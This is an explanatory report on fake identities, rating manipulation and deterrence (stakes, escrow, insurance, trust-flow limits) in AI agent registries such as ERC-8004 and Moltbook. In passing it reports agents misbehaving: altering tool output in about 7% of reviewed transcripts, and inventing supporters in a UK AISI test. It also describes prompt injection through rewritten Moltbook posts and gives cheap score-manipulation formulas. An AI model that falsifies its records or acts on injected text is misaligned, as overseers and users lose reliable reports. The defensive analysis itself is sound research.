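*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a protocol from MolTrust, a company that runs a trust registry for agents. The protocol tests whether enough independent organisations have adopted a set of rules. An attacker can create enough names to meet a minimum number of adopters, so the protocol also requires the adopters to belong to several separate clusters, which it computes from who endorses whom. It also limits the share of any one actor or cluster and imposes a waiting period in which others can object.

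An attacker would find it harder to meet all these conditions than any one of them. But the limit on each actor works only if the protocol can already identify which names belong to that actor, and a patient attacker could build several clusters that look separate.

### Rented and stolen identities

A fraudster can also use identities that really belong to different people. If the fraudster takes over the agents of fifty manufacturers, the marketplace will correctly find that they have fifty owners.

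Renting verified accounts may be easier than stealing them. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass a personhood check and then hand the account to a bot. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The paper cites an estimate that the illicit trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. Such a wide range suggests that nobody has measured the trade well.

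When people rent out their identities, *c* is the price a stranger will accept for the use of theirs. A limit of one account per person raises that price on a dating site, because someone who rents out their only account cannot use the site. The limit raises it much less on a marketplace for server hardware, because most people don't want an account there and give up little by renting theirs out.

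Issuers can make credentials expire and ask holders to prove regularly that they still control them. The fraudster must then keep paying the lenders, but honest holders must repeat the checks too. The marketplace could hold lenders responsible for what their accounts do, although some will have too little money to be worth pursuing. It could also require a deposit, which raises the cost of each name without identifying anyone. None of this helps if the issuer sells credentials for people who do not exist, so Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits of issuers.

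### Counting people without tracking them

Linking agents to their owners adds to the privacy problem that permanent agent names create. If the office manager who bought chairs must present the same identifier at a furniture shop, a clinic and a recruitment site, the three can combine their records. Flanagan, who also co-wrote *Personhood credentials*, warned in December 2026 that the information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent could make such tracking possible.

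Flanagan observes that services want to identify agents for several reasons, some of which may not require identification. To give each person one welcome credit, for example, the marketplace only has to check whether it has already given that person a credit. A separate pseudonym for each service is enough for that.

These pseudonyms stop sites from tracking users through the credential itself, but sites can still match email addresses, payment cards and browser settings. Anyone who orders servers also has to give a delivery address. Adler and colleagues also warn that a dishonest site could trick users into uploading an identity document by claiming that they need it to renew their credential.

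Hosts also cannot usefully warn each other about fraudsters, because each person has a different pseudonym at each host. A fraudster banned from the marketplace can therefore still cheat once at every other host. A group of hosts could agree to put the same name into the hash, so that each person had one pseudonym across the group and a ban at one host applied at all of them. But the hosts could then also combine their records on every honest user.

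Mistaken bans would also do more damage. Someone banned for breaking a rule by accident can usually open another account today, but a personhood credential would prevent that, so the appeals process would matter more.

A seller who loses money to an unnamed principal also has nobody to sue, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. For a large order, the marketplace could require a named principal, or an independent body could hold the name and release it only if an arbitrator rules for the seller. The buyer would have to trust that body to keep the name secret otherwise.

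## What happened when anyone could register an agent?

If extra names cost almost nothing and benefit their owner, an open system should fill up with them. Two systems from early 2026 offer some evidence: ERC-8004, a set of public registries where agents can list themselves and collect reviews, and Moltbook, a social network for agents.

### Three registries on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly, so no single company can alter or delete an entry. It can also run programs called smart contracts, which anyone can use for a small fee. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed using such contracts to help agents from different organisations find and assess each other. The contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The design has three registries:

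- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and records which blockchain address owns it. An address is an account that anyone can create for free by generating a key pair.
- The *reputation registry* holds ratings of agents.
- The *validation registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might rerun a task, for example, and forfeit a deposit for reporting the result wrongly.

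The design keeps only short entries on the blockchain. An identity entry points to a registration file, which gives the agent's name, description and service addresses. For each rating, the contract stores a number and two labels. The blockchain's log also contains a link to any longer review and a hash of it. The hash would reveal a later change to the review, but it does not keep the file available or show that the review is true.

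The reputation contract rejects ratings from an agent's owner and from any address the owner has authorised to manage the agent. Anyone else can submit one. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* confirms that reviewers need no deposit and can use new addresses. They also don't have to show that they have ever used the agent.

An earlier revision of *ERC-8004* on Ethereum's standards site required the agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. One participant in the discussion thread objected that this discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil attacks, and the deployed contracts do not require such authorisation. The objection was right about Sybil attacks, because a dishonest owner would authorise its own extra addresses. But the rule did make it harder for strangers to post false bad reviews.

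ERC-8004 does not handle payments, but reviewers can attach evidence of payment to their reviews. Many agents pay through a protocol called x402. The server answers a request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. A third party checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

### Who registered

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on the three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They left out the validation registry because they found no working deployment of it.

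| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers (addresses) | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
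| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 registrations had a valid file that listed a service. Xiong and colleagues call these services live, but they count every listed service, whether or not it works. They also required files to follow the standard's format exactly, which could exclude some working agents, but including services from non-compliant files raises the three shares only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

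Many of the other registrations were empty. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file, and on Base, 37% had none. An owner may reasonably reserve an entry before an agent is ready, but most owners who added a link later did so within a day. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but these were highly repetitive. One stock description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on that blockchain.

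The top 1% of addresses that owned agents held 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base. A few people may each have claimed thousands of agents, but some platforms also register agents for their customers. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1% held only 12.1%. Ownership there may have been more even, or a few parties may have used many addresses. Yaish and colleagues' proof implies that no one can tell which from figures for addresses.

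The registries were less than four months old when the study ended, so its results describe a launch period. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. That is over three times the May total, although it may cover more blockchains. It also counts registrations, so just as many of the entries could be empty.

### What it costs to change a score

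Buyers have to work out what an agent's ratings mean before using them, because reviewers used the same field for star ratings, percentages, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Labels do not solve this, because some reviewers who used the label "review" scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

The contract can average whichever ratings the buyer selects. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating *v* moves the average to any target *t* when

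*v* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero, and the contract would accept it because it allows values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸.

Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still add top ratings. Raising the average from *m* to *t* takes

*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

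ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more to reach 90. In Xiong and colleagues' data the median agent needed only one, mainly because most agents had few ratings to begin with. The cost of manipulation in the table is therefore the fee for one review.

The ban on rating oneself adds almost nothing to this cost, because the contract compares addresses and has no information about who controls them. An owner can create a new address, send it enough money for the fee and submit the rating from there.

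If buyers ignored reviews without evidence, they would have almost none left. Between 98.7% and 100% of the reviews on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type x402 uses. A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that agents rarely rated each other and that most feedback came from ordinary user accounts.

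There was also little money to steal. Agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. The median cost of manipulation was 259 times lower than that median income, so faking a rating could still be profitable. But Xiong and colleagues did not try to find out whether any buyer lost money because of a false score, so their results are strong evidence that manipulation is cheap but much weaker evidence about the harm it does. Fraudsters would have more reason to try in a marketplace for $20,000 server orders, though buyers would also have more reason to check.

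### How the study flagged Sybils

A new address needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up which address first sent money to each reviewer, then which address first funded that sender, and so on back to a starting point. They grouped reviewers who shared a starting point, even across blockchains, and flagged them as Sybils. They did not count smart contracts as funders because unrelated people may receive money through the same contract.

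Cryptocurrency exchanges can also make strangers look like one party, because an exchange may pay thousands of customers from one ordinary address. Xiong and colleagues do not report removing exchanges' addresses or checking their flags against known owners. Tracing the money back through several senders makes such mistakes more likely. The flagged shares are better read as the proportion of reviewers with a common source of funds than as the proportion proved to be fake.

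The reviews with proof of payment are a reason for particular caution. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for reviews with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are of little use because nobody verifies them. But they also report that 669 of these 770 proofs contain a payment code that matches a real settled payment, so at least about 600 of the flagged reviews must have cited real payments. Either Sybils were making purchases, or they were copying codes from other people's purchases, or the method was flagging real customers. The records don't show which, because nearly all the payments went through a shared holding account that hides which agent received the money.

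The reviewers' behaviour is more convincing. On BNB Smart Chain, the method flagged 59.2% of reviewers. These were 45 addresses that wrote over 28,000 reviews. Twenty of them, all with the same original funder, wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents and gave a score of 70 nearly three-quarters of the time. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Unrelated customers of an exchange would be very unlikely to do this. The main method could miss groups like this one because it excluded contracts as funders, so it may flag too few reviewers as well as too many.

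Among agents that also had other reviews, flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Some flagged reviews may come from automated services that score thousands of agents from several addresses and whose operators don't mean to deceive anyone, but a buyer would still be wrong to count those addresses as independent opinions.

### What the researchers recommend

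ERC-8004's designers never offered the plain average as a verdict on an agent. They warned in the earlier revision that Sybils could inflate reputations, and they expected other companies to build better scores from the public data. Quicknode, for example, gives less weight to reviews from addresses with little history. But such a score protects only the people who use it, and Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for judging reviewers did not yet exist.

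They recommend six changes, which they have not tested:

- Define a standard check for whether an agent is active, and hide inactive ones from searches.
- Give each label a fixed unit and range, and create one standard overall rating.
- Replace the average with a median or a similar measure, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require every review to refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
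- Make influence over a score more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example through a deposit.
- Limit the combined influence of reviewers with a common funder, and extend the ban on self-rating to addresses that share a funder with the owner.

The activity check looks like the easiest to adopt because it does not require working out who owns what. The last recommendation would make fraud more expensive, but it has the same weakness as the study's own method. An honest customer could lose the right to review an agent just because the agent's owner used the same exchange. An owner can also satisfy a payment requirement by buying from its own agent through a second address, and get most of the money back.

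### Moltbook

Moltbook lets agents post, comment and vote. It became famous at the end of January 2026, when it reported 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found its database open to the public. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

The average does not show what a typical owner did. Moltbook set no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a few people running a short program could have registered most of them. The site also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, and a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

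Moltbook allowed owners to register many agents, so those who did were not necessarily cheating. The mistake was to treat the number of registrations as the number of independent participants. Unlike the ERC-8004 registries, Moltbook kept a list linking agents to owners' accounts, so it could have published the number of owners or limited how many agents each could register. The site was also only days old and attracting many curious visitors, so the ratio of agents to owners may be a poor guide to how people would use an established service.

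The open database was a separate failure, and it would have been just as dangerous if Moltbook had vetted every owner. Moltbook's web pages contained a database key. This is normally safe because the database restricts what visitors can do with the key, but Moltbook had not set up those restrictions. Anyone who found the key could read the login tokens of all 1.5 million agents and post as any of them. They could also read 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services.

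Visitors could also change posts without logging in. After Moltbook's first repairs blocked access to the sensitive data, Wiz's researchers could still rewrite a live post. An attacker could have used this for prompt injection, because every agent that read an altered post would have seen it under the original author's name. Wiz does not report that anyone did this, but it questions whether the posts, votes and karma from that period are genuine. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, so others may have found it too. Moltbook finished the repairs about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

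## When does losing an identity cost enough to keep agents honest?

Suppose a dealer's sales agent takes $20,000 for servers and never ships them. The marketplace bans it, and the next morning the dealer returns with a new agent, a new name and no complaints on record. This is called whitewashing, and unlike a Sybil attack, it needs only one name at a time. After a ban, the dealer only has to get another name and rebuild its trade. In an open registry such as ERC-8004, a name costs little more than a transaction fee, so most of the deterrence has to come from how others treat newcomers.

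### What free names cost honest newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much cooperation is possible when people can change names freely. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Each period, a share α of the members leaves and an equal number of newcomers replaces them. Everyone can look up what any name has done, but nobody can tell a newcomer from a cheat with a new name.

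Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent, because members can cheat anyone who misbehaved in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else. If names are free to replace, a member who misbehaves can escape this punishment by taking a new one. The members could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then one accident or one malicious member would end cooperation for everybody.

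A convention of "paying dues" does survive occasional mistakes. Newcomers cooperate, while established members cheat them some of the time. A new name is then unattractive because its owner has to pay the dues again. When the population is large and mistakes are rare, the average gain per period is

1 − α / (2 − α)

instead of 1. If a tenth of the members leave each period, the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does substantially better. The loss is small here because cheating gains a member only 1 more than cooperating. Dues large enough to discourage the theft of a $20,000 payment would be a much heavier burden, and honest newcomers would have to pay them too.

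Dues take many forms. New sellers on eBay accepted lower prices, and newcomers who traded playing cards by post had to send their cards first. The marketplace's low starting limits are also dues, but Friedman and Resnick find this form less efficient. A discount for an established customer benefits that customer, whereas a limit prevents trades that would have benefited both sides.

An entry fee makes the dues explicit, but like any charge for names, it is hardest on traders with little money. If a wealthy operator cares a hundredth as much about each dollar as a poorer trader does, the fee has to be a hundred times as high to have the same effect.

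Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is for an intermediary to issue each person only one permanent name per "arena", such as a group of marketplaces. People can still trade under ordinary names, but others distrust those who do, so honest traders choose permanent names and no longer need to pay dues. The intermediary does not learn which name belongs to whom, although it could guess if the holder starts using the name immediately. Personhood credentials develop the same idea and also hide this link from the issuer. Both schemes are weaker if people rent out their names.

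### A condition for honesty

Where an operator can replace its names, the marketplace can still estimate whether cheating pays. Suppose an agent earns *h* per period by trading honestly, and its operator values income one period later at a fraction *d* of income now. Honest trade for ever is then worth

*V* = *h* + *dh* + *d*²*h* + … = *h* / (1 − *d*)

The agent could instead steal *g* now. It would forfeit a stake *s* (a deposit that it loses if someone proves misconduct), pay *k* to re-enter, earn nothing for *T* periods, and then trade as before. Theft is therefore worth *g* − *s* − *k* + *d*^(*T*+1) × *V*. Honesty pays at least as well when

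*V* × (1 − *d*^(*T*+1)) + *k* + *s* ≥ *g*

The table gives the largest theft that each arrangement deters. It assumes that *h* = $10 and *d* = 0.95, so *V* = $200, and that re-entry costs almost nothing.

| Idle periods after a theft | No stake | $50 stake, always forfeited | $50 stake, forfeited half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $60 | $35 |
| 10 | $86 | $136 | $111 |
| 20 | $132 | $182 | $157 |
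| For ever | $200 | $250 | $225 |

If a thief can re-enter immediately under a new identity, it loses only the current period's earnings, so any theft above $10 is worthwhile. Making it sit idle for ten periods first raises that threshold to about $86. Ten more idle periods add only $46, because the operator cares less about distant income. Even a permanent ban that nobody could evade would deter only thefts of up to $200. An agent with these earnings should not handle a $20,000 order without a stake of nearly the same size.

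The figures in the last column hold if the agent loses its name after every theft but loses the stake only when someone can prove a fault. If half of all thefts went unnoticed, the agent would keep its name after those thefts, and the threshold with ten idle periods would drop from $111 to about $73.

The condition also shows how an operator might get round the rules. If the ten idle periods are just a wait after registration, a dealer can register spare names in advance and switch to one the day it cheats, which reduces *T* to zero. The wait deters the dealer only if each name has to do something costly during it, or if the marketplace ties the names to one verified principal. A dealer can also cheat all its customers on the same day. That multiplies *g* by the number of open orders but leaves *s* unchanged, so the stake has to grow with the total value of those orders.

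ERC-8004 applies a similar principle. According to Xiong and colleagues, it relies on customer reviews for low-value tasks and reserves independent checks of the work for high-value ones.

### Why a good reputation can tempt an agent

In the simple condition, *g* is fixed, but agents with better records attract larger orders and so have more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) include this effect in a fuller model in *Tempting the Agent*. An agent's reputation has a level *F*, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity *M*, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both lie between 0 and 1. They determine *v*(*F*, *M*), the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent. A high rating attracts more business when a long record supports it.

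In each period the agent either works honestly or steals. Honest work earns a fee *f* on each unit of business, minus the cost of doing the work well and of keeping a stake locked up. Good work raises *F*, and continued trade builds up *M*. If the agent steals, it takes a share θ of its current business, then loses its stake, which is a fraction κ of that business, and pays a reset cost. It continues under its old name with a lower rating or under a new name with almost no record.

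An example with their baseline numbers shows how the two forces compete. The agent can steal 70% of the business in hand or earn a 6% fee on it. Resetting costs 0.05, on a scale where the most business an agent can attract is 1, and a new name attracts only 0.01. There is no stake, and reputation changes so slowly that a thief practically never recovers. With *d* = 0.9:

- At maximum business, honest work is worth 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.60. Theft brings in 0.70 − 0.05, plus about 0.005 from later trade under the new name, or 0.655 in all. The agent steals.
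- At 30% of maximum business, honest work is worth 0.18 and theft about 0.165. The agent stays honest.

The switch comes at about 45% of maximum business. An agent can therefore be honest until it has built a good name and then cheat, which is the last-mile betrayal that Reid and colleagues warn about. But with *d* = 0.95, honest work at maximum business is worth 1.2, far more than theft. In general, when reputation changes slowly and there is no stake, a better reputation increases the temptation to cheat if θ × (1 − *d*) is greater than *f*, and reduces the temptation if θ × (1 − *d*) is smaller. For reputation to keep agents honest, a marketplace should favour trades in which honest margins are high and agents hold little of other people's money.

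Gatta and colleagues prove more generally that a better or more mature reputation never makes an agent's prospects worse, which is why they call it capital. They also prove that theft becomes more attractive if a thief can keep more of its reputation, provided the value of future trade is otherwise the same. Cutting a thief's rating but leaving its long record intact is therefore a weaker punishment than making it start again. Since a real cheat could either keep its old identity or start a new one, whichever suited it, the marketplace has to penalize both.

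They also solved the full model numerically on a grid of 300 reputation levels and 300 maturities, and measured the share of combinations at which theft pays. That share was generally smaller when thieves had to start again, when stakes were higher and when agents cared more about the future. The simple formula matched the full solution almost exactly when each period's new evidence carried 0.1% of the weight in an agent's reputation. At 10% or 20% the match was noticeably worse, and temptation could rise with reputation in one range and fall in another. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real market, so they are better evidence of how the forces interact than of how large a stake should be.

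### What a stake costs honest agents

In the example with *d* = 0.9, a stake of about 8% of the business in hand would make honesty the better choice at every level of reputation, if keeping money locked up costs 3% of its value per period. The stake can be much smaller than the 70% an agent could steal because future earnings provide most of the incentive to stay honest. The 8% figure assumes that a thief loses the stake every time.

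An honest agent pays for the locked money in every period, while a thief loses the stake once. Gatta and colleagues find that when this cost per period exceeds 1 − *d*, a larger stake can increase the temptation to steal for an agent with a lot of business. In the slow-changing case, the added temptation never turns an honest agent into a thief, as long as the cost of the stake stays below the agent's fees. They leave open what happens when it does not.

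In the model, larger stakes also reduce the quality of honest work. An agent works hard to attract future orders, and each extra order is worth less if it requires another deposit. The best policy for a marketplace is therefore to require the smallest stake that prevents theft, preferably one that earns interest while locked up.

Even a modest rate can exclude small firms. A dealer with forty open orders of $20,000 each has $800,000 of its customers' money at risk. Covering all of it would require an $800,000 stake, and covering 8% would require $64,000. A large dealer can take $64,000 from its reserves, but a two-person firm may have to borrow it at high interest. Stakes are fairer than entry fees in one respect, because honest firms get the money back, but they still favour firms with capital. A third party could post the stake for a small firm it has vetted, in which case the firm would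 have to convince a guarantor instead of raising the money itself.

### Who decides that an agent has misbehaved?

Entry fees need no judge, but Friedman and Resnick point out that deposits require some authority to decide when a participant forfeits one. Ideally, software can check whether the rule was broken. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's provider makes specific promises, such as never to email anyone outside an approved list, and puts money behind each one. Software around the agent records its actions and sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the record after each step, so nobody can alter the record later without detection. A customer who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to give the record to an independent verifier, or it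 loses automatically.

The agent's own account would not be good enough evidence. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite METR, which investigated the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face and found that agents had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

On records from three existing sets of agent tasks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any, and in 79.8% when the agents kept more structured records. It caught over 90% of successful prompt injections but fewer than 20% of the runs in which customer-service agents broke company policy. The more structured records raised the second figure to about 60%. When a customer had given permission in ordinary conversation, the system often had no structured record of it to check.

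The system also raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without a violation, or 7.4% with better records. Of the 22 false alarms with better records, 15 arose because information was unstructured and 7 because a rule was open to interpretation. In one of the 15, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and supplied her address. The system flagged the email because the address was not on the approved list.

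These error rates matter a great deal in the simple condition. Suppose customers challenged every honest job and each false alarm cost the agent its $50 stake. The agent would lose $3.35 per period on average, and *V* would fall from $200 to $133. With ten idle periods and a 63.6% chance of proving a theft, the threshold would be about $89, barely above the $86 threshold without a stake. In practice customers would challenge far fewer jobs, but some might look for harmless actions that technically break a rule. Thieves who plan ahead would also be harder to catch than the agents in these tests, which did not try to hide anything from the verifier.

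Mistakes create a similar difficulty even when the facts are clear. Friedman and Resnick's model applies the same punishment to accidents and deliberate cheating, because otherwise every cheater would claim it was an accident. A marketplace could make the forfeiture smaller for a first offence, but operators who changed names after each offence would then always get the smaller forfeiture.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) sorts claims by the quality of their evidence. If an agent deletes too much of a customer's database, for example, the system first restores a backup and then calculates compensation for what is still missing. It can settle the claim automatically if the database provider signed the records or anyone can replay the action from public data. If only the operator's software signed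 the records, an arbitrator has to decide. The system excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damaged reputations because nobody can reliably limit or measure these losses in advance.

An automatic claim succeeds unless somebody disputes it in time, so watchers need a reason to check. A watcher who disputes a claim puts up a bond, which it loses if the dispute fails, and gains the claimant's bond if the dispute succeeds. If both bonds are $100 and checking costs $10, an outsider should dispute only claims that are at least 55% likely to be false. If the bonds are only $10, an outsider can't profit from checking, and small false claims may go through unless the operator contests them itself.

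In a simulated database test, the system reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. A trusted company that held the money and applied the same payout rule achieved the same reduction. The blockchain is therefore useful mainly when the parties cannot agree on whom to trust with the money.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose separating the attestation of what happened from the judgment of whether it was harmful, and letting people challenge the finding of harm. In the marketplace, software could confirm that no servers arrived, and a person could decide whether the dealer was at fault. Chandra and colleagues also treat the size of a bond as a sign of the operator's confidence in the agent, though this sign is less reliable when operators differ greatly in wealth.

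### Escrow and insurance

Unlike a stake, which punishes theft, escrow reduces how much an agent can steal. In the server sale, the marketplace could hold the buyer's $20,000 until the goods arrive. The dealer's agent could not then disappear with the money, so the marketplace would have less reason to care how many names the dealer had used. Someone still has to confirm delivery, and a dealer without the servers in stock needs enough cash to buy them before it is paid.

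Escrow cannot protect money that an agent needs up front to do its job. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that treats the agent's fee and the customer's funds separately. In its example, an agent charges $2 to convert US$10 to Canadian dollars. The fee stays in escrow until someone checks the result, but the agent must have the $10 first. An underwriter agrees to cover the loss of that $10 for a $0.20 premium, provided the agent's provider deposits $1. If the customer declines the premium or the provider refuses the deposit, a person must explicitly accept the whole risk before the money moves.

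The premium depends on the chance of a loss and on how much of it the deposit would cover. If a $20,000 job has a 2% chance of total loss and the deposit covers half, the underwriter expects to lose 0.02 × $10,000 = $200. It would charge somewhat more to cover its costs and profit. A small firm may afford this much more easily than a $20,000 stake. The 2% is hard to estimate, especially for an agent with a new name or a model that the operator replaced last week. A cautious underwriter would charge such agents more, which is another way for newcomers to pay dues.

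Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Friedman and Resnick raised this objection to insurance for online auctions, and noted that escrow adds significant transaction costs. The provider's deposit reduces this carelessness because the provider bears part of every loss. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues warn that a provider could also drain the insurance reserve by making its own agent break a promise and claiming the payout through accounts it controls, before real customers can claim. Anyone could see the empty reserve afterwards, but that would do little to deter a provider that can return under a new identity.

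### Does a penalty on the operator change what the agent does?

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an agent, so enforcement has to come from smart contracts. But a contract that takes money from an agent's account still takes it from whoever funded the account, so the honesty condition is best read as a condition on operators. It applies directly when a dealer deliberately sets up its agent to take payments and disappear. Gatta and colleagues' assumption that an agent weighs future profits consistently also fits a business better than a language model partway through a task.

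When an agent misbehaves by accident or after a prompt injection, the penalty can work only by leading its operator to take precautions, such as choosing a better model, lowering the spending limit or requiring approval for large orders. The choice of model may matter a good deal. In tests by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, two smaller models broke at least one rule in 123 of 164 and 151 of 163 customer-service runs, while an agent with a more advanced model did so in 8 of 60 office tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, and the study did not test whether a stake led anyone to choose the better model.

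Once an operator has taken the precautions it knows about, a larger stake makes its service more expensive without making its agent safer. The agent that invented supporters in the UK AISI test was not serving its operator's interests, and nothing suggests that it would have stopped because the institute had money at risk. A stake could have helped if it had led the institute to restrict the agent's internet access beforehand.

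## Can reputation scores resist manufactured praise?

Deposits and escrow limit what a buyer can lose to a dealer, but the buyer still has to choose a dealer. Many marketplaces help by showing an average rating. An average gives every rater equal influence, so a dealer that can create raters, as anyone can in the ERC-8004 registries, can gain as much influence as it wants.

A median resists a few extreme ratings but not a majority. If ten real buyers have rated a dealer, 11 false buyers who all give the same rating can set the median. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared rating service that gives less weight to old ratings and treats scores based on few ratings with caution. This helps when ratings are stale or scarce, but false buyers can supply many fresh ones. The service also asks raters for evidence, which helps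 only if somebody checks it.

A system can also weight raters by their record. In RepVote, a scheme from *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents report each other's misconduct, and enough weighted reports trigger a check. A new reporter starts with a weight of 2/3, which rises or falls as checks confirm or refute its reports. An agent can hide false reports among true ones. Even if each false report affects its weight three times as much as a true one, an agent half of whose reports are false keeps a weight of 0.25. It would have more weight if it rejoined under a new name, because it would start again at 2/3.

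In EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for file-sharing networks, each participant scores the others from its own dealings with them. The algorithm weights each score by how much the network trusts the participant who gave it, and repeats the calculation until the results settle. It also gives permanent weight to a few participants that the designers trust from the start. A thousand fake accounts that praise only each other therefore gain nothing unless somebody outside the group trusts one of them.

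Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, object that EigenTrust assumes fairly stable identities. It does not account for operators who replace an agent's code, or agents that are reliable in one kind of work and dishonest in another. They propose a successor with separate reputations for different topics, but have tested it only in simulations. With EigenTrust, buyers must also decide for themselves how much money a given score justifies.

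### Trust as a limited flow

A trust network replaces the score with dollar limits. Each participant has a limit on how much it will risk on each of the others it knows, and a buyer can pay a stranger only through a chain of these limits. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent trusts a parts supplier for $50, and the supplier trusts a dealer for $20, the agent can pay the dealer up to $20. Several chains can together support a larger payment. Each payment ties up part of every limit along its route until the buyer reports on the result.

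Suppose a fraudster runs a group of agents. One honest participant trusts a member of the group for $20, and another trusts a different member for $10. The fraudster then adds a thousand agents that trust each other for a million dollars each. Any payment from an honest buyer to the group still has to cross one of the two links into it, so honest buyers together can never have more than $30 at risk with the group at one time.

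In general, if H is the set of honest participants, A is the attacker's set and c(i, j) is the amount that i trusts j for, then

money at risk ≤ sum of c(i, j) over all i in H and j in A

New agents inside A add nothing to this sum unless an honest participant trusts them. The links from H to A form a *cut*, because removing them would separate the two sets. In 2011, Post, Shah and Mislove used this kind of limit against fraud in online marketplaces.

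The same limit applies to honest newcomers, because they look the same in the network as a fraudster's new agents. A new server dealer with a single $10 link can have only $10 of sales outstanding, however good its servers are.

Zhang and colleagues, who designed the AgentValve payment system, measured how restrictive this could be. They built a trust network from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with 1,055 participants and about 1.5 links per participant. They then tried 100 payments of at most about $12. Every buyer had a chain of links to its seller, but the limits were too low for 44% of the payments to go through by any route. In simulated networks where every participant had six outgoing links, nearly all payments went through if the rules allowed long enough routes. A mature market should therefore be less restrictive overall, but newcomers will have few links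 in any market.

### AgentValve: approving payments

AgentValve enforces these limits with a smart contract. It starts from a few "trust roots", participants that the design assumes are honest. A new dealer pays a non-refundable fee and gets a link of the same value from a root, so a $10 fee supports $10 of outstanding sales. A fraudster can also buy links, but it pays a dollar in fees for each dollar of extra exposure.

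A payment then works as follows:

1. The buyer's software finds a route to the dealer with enough unused trust.
2. The contract checks the route, pays the dealer and reserves the amount on every link, all in one indivisible step. Two buyers therefore cannot rely on the same $20 of trust at the same moment.
3. The buyer gives feedback. Praise releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the buyer to the dealer, worth as much as the purchase. A complaint permanently destroys the reserved trust on every link of the route. Neutral feedback, or silence until a deadline, releases the trust but adds nothing.

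A complaint does not return the buyer's money, so AgentValve limits fraud without compensating its victims. An honest dealer also has to build trust slowly. Before it can take a $20,000 order, it needs at least $20,000 of incoming links, which it can get only from fees and earlier satisfied customers. This slow start is another form of the disadvantage newcomers face when new identities are easy to create.

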